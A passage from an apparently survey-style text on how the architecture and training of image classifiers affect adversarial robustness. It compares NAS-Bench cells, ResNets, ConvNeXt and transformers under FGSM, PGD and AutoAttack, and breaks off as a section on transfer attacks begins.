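In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all 6,466 networks after standard training. They used FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and APGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. They targeted the least likely class with PGD, so the PGD results overstate robustness to untargeted attacks.

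The arrangement of a cell made a large difference to robustness even when the number of parameters stayed the same. Among 408 networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions per cell, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over attacks and budgets, ranged from 21% to 40%. Some of that spread may reflect differences in clean accuracy, and the average includes weak attacks as well as strong ones.

None of the 20 most robust of these 408 networks had a convolution on the direct connection from the first node to the last. Most placed their two convolutions one after the other. A skip connection from the first node to the last did no apparent harm as long as the cell also had stacked convolutions. Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking convolutions improves robustness, but this is a pattern among the most robust networks, not the result of a controlled test.

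They also checked whether robustness could be predicted before training from the size of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value) or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (which describes how sharply the loss curves). The Jacobian ranked the networks fairly well for FGSM and for other attacks at small budgets, but poorly at larger budgets, especially under APGD. The Hessian was about as predictive.

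Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, combined 15 such measures to predict the accuracy of each trained network. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The attacks had a budget of 1/255.

| Images | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
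| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

On CIFAR-10, a single Jacobian-based measure predicted clean accuracy with an R² of 0.84, but its R² for accuracy under PGD was −0.31, worse than predicting the average for every architecture. Robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on more than the properties that make an architecture accurate. The gap between the two R² values is much smaller on ImageNet16-120.

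### Rank correlation

Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree. For n networks, let d be the difference between a network's rank on one measure and its rank on the other. The coefficient is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Consider four invented networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, small budget | Robust accuracy, large budget |
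|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 50% | 0.2% |
| B | 93% | 52% | 0.1% |
| C | 90% | 40% | 0.3% |
| D | 80% | 30% | 0.4% |

At the small budget, only A and B change places compared with the clean ranking. The squared differences add up to 2, and the coefficient is 0.8. At the large budget they add up to 18, and the coefficient is −0.8. This is weak evidence that accuracy harms robustness, because neighbouring networks are only ten images apart out of 10,000 test images. If A withstood the attack on 30 more images, the coefficient would be 0.2.

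### The same networks after adversarial training

In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same 6,466 designs adversarially, with seven PGD steps per image and a budget of 8/255. They trained each design three times on each of the three image sets, about 58,000 runs in all, and tested the trained networks with 20 steps of PGD. They then compared their rankings with those from Jung and colleagues' data. These are the Spearman coefficients for CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255.

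| Measure | Compared with | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean, standard training | PGD, standard training | 0.322 |
| Clean, standard training | FGSM, standard training | 0.891 |
| FGSM, standard training | PGD, standard training | 0.487 |
| Clean, standard training | PGD, adversarial training | 0.970 |
| PGD, standard training | PGD, adversarial training | 0.382 |

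The standard networks rank very differently under PGD than under FGSM, so the 0.891 probably reflects where a single step fails more than it reflects robustness. Someone who tested the networks only with FGSM would conclude that accurate networks are robust.

Clean accuracy after standard training, with its coefficient of 0.970, is an excellent guide for choosing a cell to train adversarially, and much better than PGD accuracy after standard training. Neither coefficient between clean accuracy and PGD accuracy is negative, so this family of networks does not show the downward trend that Su and colleagues found among 18 published networks.

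### Accuracies near zero

Clean accuracy seems to predict robustness after adversarial training, but the low coefficient after standard training is harder to interpret. It could mean that clean accuracy predicts little there. However, most networks with standard training have almost no robust accuracy left at 8/255, so their ranking under PGD depends on a few images each, as in the large-budget column for the four invented networks. That alone could produce a low coefficient. Jung and colleagues also found that rankings under multi-step attacks did not carry over from one image set to another. Either noise or robustness that depends on the images would produce that result.

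Real disagreement between clean accuracy and robustness is easier to tell from noise at a smaller perturbation budget. At 1/255, Jung and colleagues found that networks chosen for high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 had about 18% accuracy under APGD, while the most robust network in the collection had 54%. This 36-point gap is far too large to come from a few images, so picking the most accurate network after standard training misses the most robust ones. However, the network that reached 54% may have much lower clean accuracy, so the gap does not show that choosing it would improve robustness without losing clean accuracy.

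### Disagreement among the best networks

The coefficient of 0.985 needs a similar check, because it describes the whole family and most users want only the best few networks. Suppose two rankings of n networks agree except that the top k appear in reverse order. The squared differences then add up to k(k² − 1)/3, and the coefficient is approximately

1 − 2(k/n)³.

With n = 6,466 and k = 1,200, the coefficient is 0.987, so the 1,200 best networks could be in exactly reverse order and it would still be above 0.985. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) suggest in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* that Precision@K may be more useful for finding the very best designs. Precision@K is the share of the top K networks on one measure that are also in the top K on the other.

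Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker networks and less well among the strongest. Even so, choosing by clean accuracy loses less than half a point of robust accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 36 points after standard training at 1/255. When the researchers used a search program that looked up 150 networks and selected for clean accuracy, it found networks that averaged 47.8% under PGD at 8/255. Selecting for PGD accuracy instead gave 48.1%, and the network with the best average over all the attacks scored 48.2%.

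Much of the 0.985 probably comes from cells that learn poorly. Wu and colleagues grouped the networks by how many of the six connections carry no signal and picked the most robust network in each group.

| Empty connections | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

A cell with four empty connections has little capacity to learn, and it does badly on both clean and attacked images. In the ten best adversarially trained networks, most connections are 3×3 convolutions, while the direct connection from the first node to the last is usually a skip connection. This design is close to a ResNet block and agrees with what Jung and colleagues saw in their most robust cells. The best cells are also among the largest, since 3×3 convolutions have the most parameters. The rankings after adversarial training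 were similar on all three image sets, unlike the multi-step rankings after standard training.

AdvRush is a search method designed for robustness. According to *HERCULES* (2026), it penalises large Hessian eigenvalues to find networks whose loss changes smoothly around an image. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the network it found had 58.7% clean accuracy and 33.0% accuracy under PGD, while random search for high clean accuracy found networks averaging 77.9% and 47.0%. The Hessian penalty may not be the cause, because AdvRush extends an older search method, DARTS, which did even worse (33.2% and 21.3%).

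### Larger images and other designs

Both sets of results come from images no more than 32 pixels wide and from networks built with one kind of cell in a fixed outer layout, with no transformers. *NERO-Net* (2026), which evolves convolutional networks for robustness, argues that searching over cells prevents new kinds of design from emerging, and that adversarial training makes it hard to tell how much the architecture itself contributes. *HERCULES* nevertheless presents the adversarially trained collection as a common standard for future work.

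*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) is the closest equivalent for full-sized photographs. It trained 49 hand-designed networks on ImageNet for at most 100 passes through the data, processing the images the same way for each. Its results for WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 bear closely on VGG and ResNet. WRN-101-2 is a wide ResNet, while RepVGG-B3 is trained with skip connections that are then merged into a plain VGG-like stack. The two have almost the same parameter count and clean accuracy. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 failed on 36.6% of images for WRN-101-2 and on 23.7% for RepVGG-B3. With training matched, the ResNet was clearly harder to fool, although RepVGG's skip connections during training make it an imperfect substitute for VGG.

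Of the 49 networks, none of the five with the highest clean accuracy was among the five most robust under AutoAttack, so Precision@5 is zero. The five most accurate were four convolutional networks and Swin-B, a transformer with some convolution-like features, while the five most robust were all transformers of other designs. The robustness ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Under PGD, DeiT, a transformer, is more robust than ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

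Comparing designs trained with one recipe is not entirely fair, because a recipe can suit some designs better than others. Tang and colleagues had to use a different optimiser for the transformers, which would not train properly with the one they used for convolutional networks. The transformer ViT-B/16 reached a clean accuracy of 66.7% with their shared settings and 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers. The transformer recipe also lowered the share of images on which all their small-budget attacks failed, from 22.3% to 18.7%. Both changes came from training alone, since the architecture was the same.

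Tang and colleagues also sampled about 1,200 smaller networks from three supernets, large networks whose parts can run as separate networks with shared weights. Adding layers to the last stage or using larger filters made these networks more robust. Larger input images made them less robust, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theory predicts for ℓ∞ attacks.

Results for EfficientNets, a family in which larger networks take larger images, fit that theory more closely. Tang and colleagues found that bigger EfficientNets were less robust in ℓ∞ but more robust in ℓ1 and ℓ2. With weights of the size that theory assumes, the ℓ2 norm stays about the same as images grow, so larger images help an ℓ∞ attacker but not an ℓ2 attacker. In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) kept images at 224 pixels for every EfficientNet. Top-5 accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack rose from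 8.1% for the smallest network, B0, to 17.0% for B4, but fell to 11.2% for B7. Image size therefore seems to explain much of the decline in ℓ∞ robustness that Tang and colleagues found.

### Searched and hand-designed networks

Devaguptapu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether networks found by search programs are more robust than those designed by people. They used standard training for every network and attacked with ten PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Flowers-102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. DARTS and its later version, PC-DARTS, both find their cells by search.

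| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD | Flowers-102, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 94.1% | 52.4% | 20.0% | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 50.1% | 23.5% | 5.6% | 11.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.7% | 53.5% | 26.2% | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| DARTS | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 19.3% |
| PC-DARTS | 97.1% | 60.6% | 9.8% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

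On CIFAR-10, the searched networks are more accurate on clean images and under FGSM but much less accurate under PGD. The networks were not all trained the same way, so this difference may not reflect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Devaguptapu and colleagues either downloaded weights or trained each network until it matched its published accuracy, and DARTS networks normally train for 600 passes through the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that longer training can itself reduce robustness.

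ResNet-50 is slightly ahead of VGG16 on both CIFAR datasets but far behind it on the flowers dataset, even though both networks use batch normalisation. However, PGD accuracies above 20% are implausibly high for standard training at 8/255, so the attack was probably too weak to show which network is more robust.

Devaguptapu and colleagues also compared networks within the DARTS family, which avoids the difference in training. They assembled networks from randomly chosen cells and trained them by the usual DARTS procedure. Over four runs on CIFAR-10, these networks averaged 95.6% clean accuracy and 14.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 97% and 7% to 10% for the searched networks. The random networks' PGD accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Choosing cells for clean accuracy may therefore have reduced robustness somewhat, but four runs are too few to be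 confident.

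## Architecture and accuracy after adversarial training

After adversarial training, networks keep a substantial share of their accuracy under strong attacks, so differences between designs no longer come down to a few images and are much easier to measure. Unlike the earlier tests, which showed how fragile designs are after ordinary training, this comparison shows how robust they can become when training aims for robustness.

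### The training objective

Adversarial training looks for the network weights w that give the smallest value of

average over (x, y) of [ max L(x′, y; w) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ].

Here x is a training image, y is its label and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss on any image within the perturbation budget ε, and a few steps of PGD approximate it. Setting ε to zero gives standard training.

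For a linear classifier under ℓ∞, the derivation in the first section gives the inner maximum exactly. The attack lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁, so training acts on f(x) − ε‖w‖₁ instead of f(x). In that section, classifier A had a score of 7 and an ℓ1 norm of 7, while classifier B had a score of 6 and an ℓ1 norm of 5.

| Budget ε | A: 7 − 7ε | B: 6 − 5ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
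| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A higher score means a lower loss, so A is the better solution on unaltered inputs and B is better at a budget of 1. Training can therefore produce different classifiers at different budgets.

Deep networks show a similar effect. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-152 trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 had 41.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 46.7% for a ResNet-152 trained at 4/255. Under attack at 8/255, the network trained at 16/255 was more accurate. That network also had extra layers for removing noise, so the training budget may not be the only cause.

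Attacks on adversarially trained networks also seem more dependable. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) tested seven such ImageNet networks with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Adding the other two lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. With their 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 10-point difference between two designs is very unlikely to come from the choice of images.

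### VGG and ResNet under one recipe

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) made the best-matched comparison of VGG and ResNet in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, while studying whether robust networks all learn much the same thing. They trained several designs with identical settings, including ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with batch normalisation, on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training used three PGD steps per image and ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 3.

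| Training budget | ResNet-50, clean | VGG-16, clean | ResNet-50, robust | VGG-16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 79.0% | 82.5% | 45.9% | 41.4% |
| 0.25 | 79.3% | 80.0% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.2% | 78.6% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 73.9% | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 69.9% | 66.5% | 47.5% | 45.8% |

Klabunde and colleagues attacked the standard networks with a budget of 0.25. They do not state the test budget for the adversarially trained ones, but it was probably the same as each network's training budget, because robust accuracy falls steadily down the table. With standard training, ResNet-50's robust accuracy is 4.6 points higher than VGG-16's, although VGG-16 is more accurate on clean images. After adversarial training, VGG-16 leads by about a point at the three smaller budgets, and ResNet-50 leads by 1.8 points at the largest. Each figure comes from a single training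 run, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

Design still matters despite this near-tie. DenseNet-161 has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 (25 million), but its robust accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher at every training budget. VGG-16 needed 138 million parameters to match ResNet-50.

On the full ImageNet, ResNet-50 was more accurate than VGG-16 throughout. With standard training, ResNet-50 kept 26.0% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.25, compared with 10.9% for VGG-16. Benz and colleagues also found ResNet-50 well ahead at that budget when both networks had batch normalisation. After adversarial training, ResNet-50's lead in robust accuracy was between 4 and 6 points, almost exactly its lead in clean accuracy at each training budget, so the attack lowered both networks' accuracy by about the same number of points.

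That agreement may only reflect a weak test. The ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 3 had 62.8% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy. An attack at that budget should lower accuracy by far more than three points, so Klabunde and colleagues probably used a much smaller budget for the attack. Some training runs also seem to have failed, since a DenseNet-161 trained at a budget of 1 had only 13.3% robust accuracy, while one trained at 3 had 62.7%.

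After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 scored within three points of each other, and both scored 37.7% at a training budget of 0.5. VGG did not show the large lead that earlier studies found on CIFAR-10 after standard training.

### Redesigning the ResNet

If VGG and ResNet perform similarly after adversarial training, other changes to a network may matter more than the choice between them. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed one part of ResNet-50 at a time. They kept the network at about 26 million parameters because larger networks tend to be more robust. They used a fast form of adversarial training, with a single FGSM step per image, and tested on ImageNet with ten PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

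| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 7×7 filters | 59.7% | 34.7% |
| SiLU activation | 58.2% | 34.1% |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage (usually 3, 4, 6 and 3) | 57.4% | 33.3% |
| Later downsampling | 57.1% | 33.1% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 57.8% | 32.6% |
| No batch normalisation at the start of each block | 56.2% | 31.6% |
| No batch normalisation at the end of each block | 54.2% | 29.6% |
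| Filters with gaps between their inputs | 53.0% | 28.4% |

SiLU is a smooth alternative to the usual activation, ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs. Squeeze-and-excitation rescales each filter's output by a number computed from the whole image. Every change in the table that raised robust accuracy also raised clean accuracy, and every change that lowered one lowered the other.

Batch normalisation has a fairly small effect after adversarial training. Removing one of the three normalisation layers in each block moved PGD accuracy up or down by about a percentage point. Removing all of them might have a larger effect, but these changes are much smaller than the losses that Galloway and colleagues and Benz and colleagues found after standard training.

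Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, redesigned the residual block using more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks. They started from wide ResNets, whose basic block has two 3×3 convolutions. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels (the separate feature maps in a layer) with a 1×1 convolution, applies a 3×3 convolution, and restores the channels with another 1×1 convolution. They then split the bottleneck's 3×3 convolution into parallel groups, and further into a hierarchy in which each part also receives the output of the part before it. The table shows results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for their largest CIFAR-10 networks, which all have 262 to 270 million parameters and use nearly the same amount of computation.

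| Block | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% |
| Bottleneck | 85.5% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| With parallel convolutions | 85.5% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| With hierarchical convolutions | 86.3% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| With squeeze-and-excitation and a skip connection around it | 86.6% | 60.5% | 57.8% |

The whole redesign adds 3 to 4 points, and the hierarchical convolutions contribute the most. Standard deviations over repeated runs were at most about 0.3 points, so the gain is reliable.

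The two studies got different results with squeeze-and-excitation. Huang and colleagues found that the ordinary version reduced robustness, so they added the extra skip connection, while Peng and colleagues gained two points from the ordinary version. The studies used different image sets and training methods, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Neither study found a benefit from inverted bottlenecks, which widen the middle of the block instead of narrowing it.

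Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow ResNets were more robust than shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation. Reshaping standard wide ResNets this way improved robustness by about two points with roughly half the parameters. Peng and colleagues also improved robustness by adding layers and making them narrower, until training became unstable. Depth had reduced robustness in Kent's networks, but those had no skip connections and used standard training.

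### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network made by adding features of transformers to a ResNet. Croce and Hein made these changes in steps and trained each intermediate network adversarially in ℓ∞ at 4/255. They also tested every network in ℓ2, with a budget of 2, to see whether its robustness carried over to a norm not used in training.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 |
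|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| With GELU activation | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| With patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| With patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| With patch stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The stem is the first stage of a network. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and processes each one alone, whereas ResNet's stem slides overlapping filters across the image. GELU is another smooth activation. A depth-wise convolution applies each filter to a single channel.

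The effects are not additive. GELU alone raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.5 points and the patch stem alone lowers it by 0.7, but together they raise it by 5.3. Peng and colleagues combined three changes in width that had each helped, and the resulting network was less robust than one with only the best of the three. Researchers who test one change at a time can therefore miss good combinations and choose bad ones.

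With a longer training schedule, ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7% ℓ∞ robust accuracy, the modified ResNet 44.0% and ConvNeXt-T 46.2%. Their clean accuracies ranged only from 68.9% to 70.7%. The networks are similar in size and had nearly the same training, so this is good evidence that architecture alone can raise robust accuracy by almost 10 points. Peng and colleagues report that their redesign had a similar gain over ResNet-50, 9.2 points under AutoAttack.

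The patch stem more than doubles ℓ2 accuracy while leaving ℓ∞ accuracy almost unchanged. Croce and Hein suspect that it works by reducing the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, the ℓ2 norm of a change lies between its ℓ∞ norm and √d times its ℓ∞ norm, so ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks become more alike as d falls. They did not test this explanation, and it cannot fully account for the ℓ2 results, because ConvNeXt-T also has a patch stem and its ℓ2 accuracy is nearly nine points lower than the modified ResNet's. Most of that drop appears when they add Layer Scale, which multiplies each block's output by learned numbers.

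Convolutional stems may do better still. Peng and colleagues gained slightly from a stem of 4×4 patches, more from 2×2 patches, and most from keeping ResNet's overlapping 7×7 filters and moving the downsampling that follows them to a later layer. With 3×3 or 5×5 filters in the stem, training failed because the network learned to resist only the single FGSM step used in training, not stronger attacks. Croce and Hein had to train ConvNeXt-T and the modified ResNet with two or three attack steps to avoid the same failure. Some apparent weaknesses of a design under fast adversarial training may therefore be failures of the training method.

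### Transformers and convolutional networks

Transformers use attention, which lets each patch of an image draw on information from many or all of the others. Croce and Hein summarise the dispute about the robustness of transformers. In 2021, Shao and colleagues argued that transformers with standard training resist ℓ∞ attacks better than ResNets. Bai and colleagues replied the same year that a ResNet with GELU is as robust as a transformer of similar size when both are adversarially trained.

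Croce and Hein's tests of the networks from Bai and colleagues support the reply, but only for ℓ∞, the norm used in training. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, ResNet-50 kept 36.7% accuracy and the transformer DeiT-S kept 35.6%. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, DeiT-S kept 40.1% and ResNet-50 only 15.6%. DeiT-S was also well ahead in ℓ1 (21.7% against 3.1%). The modified ResNet closed part of the gap in ℓ2, reaching 34.3%.

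Liu and colleagues make a larger comparison in ARES-Bench, their collection of test results for ImageNet classifiers. The table lists some of their adversarially trained networks, ordered by number of parameters, with their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, ViT is the original vision transformer, and XCiT combines a form of attention with convolutions.

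| Parameters | ResNet | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT | XCiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–24 million | 34.1% | – | – | 43.7% | – |
| 42–48 million | 42.2% | 54.3% | 55.6% | – | 43.1% |
| 80–84 million | – | 56.8% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| 180–189 million | – | 60.1% | 62.3% | – | 49.6% |

Swin beats ConvNeXt at every size, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points on 1,000 images. Transformers differ from one another by much more, with 10 points between Swin and XCiT at about 80 million parameters. Knowing whether a network uses attention or convolution therefore gives little idea of how robust it will be.

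The ranking of transformers also depends on training. With standard training, ViT resisted large perturbations best, while Swin-B's accuracy fell quickly as the perturbation budget grew. After adversarial training, Swin-B was nearly eight points ahead of ViT-B.

Liu and colleagues credit the success of modern designs to patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Experiments that changed one feature at a time support larger filters and, with some qualifications, patches, but not fewer activation and normalisation layers. In Croce and Hein's experiments, removing these layers as a step towards ConvNeXt lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 33.3% to 31.5%, and Peng and colleagues also found that fewer activation layers reduced robustness.

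ResNet's low scores in ARES-Bench exaggerate its disadvantage. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that the benchmark's ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule and with a different optimiser than its ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Those three were trained for 300 passes through the data, with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The XCiT networks came from another research group, which used its own training recipe.

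### Recipe, size, data and pretraining

The training recipe can matter almost as much as the architecture. Liu and colleagues measured accuracies of 30.9%, 34.1% and 36.9% under AutoAttack for three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from different sources. They also raised a Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6% without changing its design. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, contributed 5.2 points of that 6.9-point gain. The gap between ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-S in the table is 12 points, so a better recipe might close a good part of it.

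Size has a clear effect within each family. Increasing the parameter count from about 48 million to about 188 million added 5.8 points for ConvNeXt and 6.7 for Swin. Comparing a small network of one design with a large network of another would therefore be a poor way to judge either design.

Extra data also helps. The best CIFAR-10 network from Huang and colleagues had 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained on the standard images and 63.7% when trained with 500,000 additional ones.

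Pretraining did much less for robustness in Liu and colleagues' tests. Starting Swin-B from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a set of 14 million images, made adversarial training faster but hardly changed the result (57.4%, against 57.3% from a random start). Starting it from weights trained to fill in hidden parts of images gave 55.9%. Starting ViT-B from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, lowered its result from 49.7% to 42.8%.

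### How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel compared each network's clean accuracy with that of the same architecture after standard training, or of a related architecture if no figure existed. The last column uses only exact matches.

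| Images and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, all matches | Clean accuracy lost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

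Comparing each network with the best standard classifier of any design gives much larger losses, such as 17.9 points on ImageNet, but these combine the effect of adversarial training with that of using an older or smaller architecture. Matching architectures removes the second effect, but differences in training recipe and data remain. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ group used extra training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and made the loss look smaller. Only two of the 184 matched networks were more accurate than their standard counterparts, both by 0.4 points.

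ARES-Bench allows a comparison within single families. These are clean accuracies on the full ImageNet validation set.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 9.8 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 5.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 7.1 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 6.2 points |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 75.8% | 7.4 points |
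| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | 6.6 points |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 70.2% | 4.2 points |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 2.4 points |

Larger networks lose less accuracy in every family. The drop for ViT is small partly because its baseline is weak, since ViT-B reaches 84.6% with standard training if it starts from ImageNet-21K weights.

Among adversarially trained networks, clean and robust accuracy mostly rise together. Across the 19 such networks in ARES-Bench, the Spearman correlation between the two is 0.96, close to the 0.985 for the small networks in NAS-Bench-201. Larger size and better training recipes raise both, which probably explains much of the correlation. Some exceptions are sizeable. ViT-B and XCiT-S have almost the same clean accuracy on the benchmark's 1,000 test images (74.7% and 74.5%), but under AutoAttack ViT-B scores 49.7% and XCiT-S 43.1%. XCiT-M has higher clean accuracy than ViT-B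 (75.3%) but lower robust accuracy (47.0%).

These results fit parts of both theories about the trade-off. Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of nearly every design, as Tsipras and colleagues would expect. But a better architecture can raise both clean and robust accuracy, as Yang and colleagues' argument implies, and the results don't yet show a limit to these gains.

The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's survey, a modified Swin-L, has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations, the leader is still a wide ResNet, with 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. The newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include more recent progress.

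Even the strongest of these networks do not classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched individual people's choices about half the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time. The images were chosen to expose disagreement and are not typical photographs, but the results show that the features that survive adversarial training are not simply the ones people use.

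### Rankings that change with the budget and the norm

RobustBench ranks each group of networks at a single perturbation budget, but robustness curves can still cross after adversarial training, so the ranking can change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places between their best and worst ranks. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet defences moved at least two places.

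The rankings move partly because the CIFAR-10 group includes networks trained against ℓ0 attacks (which limit how many values change), ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and these networks do well in different conditions. Rankings at very small or very large budgets are also less informative, for the reasons given in the first section. A narrower range of budgets and a group trained for one norm would probably give steadier rankings.

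To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues also scored each defence by the area under its robustness curve. They divided this by the area for an imaginary defence that matches the best real one on each image. As with network Q in the first section, a few images that are very hard to attack can still raise this score.

Two ResNet-18s in the group show how much the training norm matters when the architecture is the same. Under ℓ2 attacks, the one trained against ℓ2 attacks ranked first of 20 by this score, and the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranked 13th. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network ranked 9th and the ℓ2-trained network ranked 12th. The best defence under ℓ∞ attacks ranked 16th under ℓ2 attacks.

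On ImageNet, three networks by Singh and colleagues ranked in the top four under all four norms. According to Bunzel's survey, the group added convolutional stems to ConvNeXt and ViT. The networks' consistent ranking makes such stems look promising, but it does not separate the effect of the stems from that of the rest of the design or the training recipe.

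## How well adversarial examples transfer between architectures

Nearly all the attacks described so far use the gradients of the network under test. Someone attacking a company's classifier usually cannot get those gradients, but can make adversarial examples on another network and hope that they also fool the company's. Su and colleagues tested how often this works among the 18 networks whose distances they had measured. They found that VGG's adversarial examples fooled other designs unusually often, though later studies only partly agree.

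### Reading a transfer matrix

An attacker makes adversarial examples on one network, the source, and tries them on another, the target. The transfer rate is the share of the source's adversarial examples that the target also misclassifies. A targeted attack transfers only if the target also gives the wrong label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack can transfer even if the two networks give different wrong labels.

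Researchers usually present the rates as a matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. The matrix below comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016). For each of six ImageNet networks, they computed a single pattern that changes the network's label for most images when added to them. Their algorithm goes through 10,000 training images. If the current pattern does not change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and limits the result so that no pixel value changes by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale. Each entry in the matrix is the percentage of 50,000 new images whose label changed.

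| Source | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
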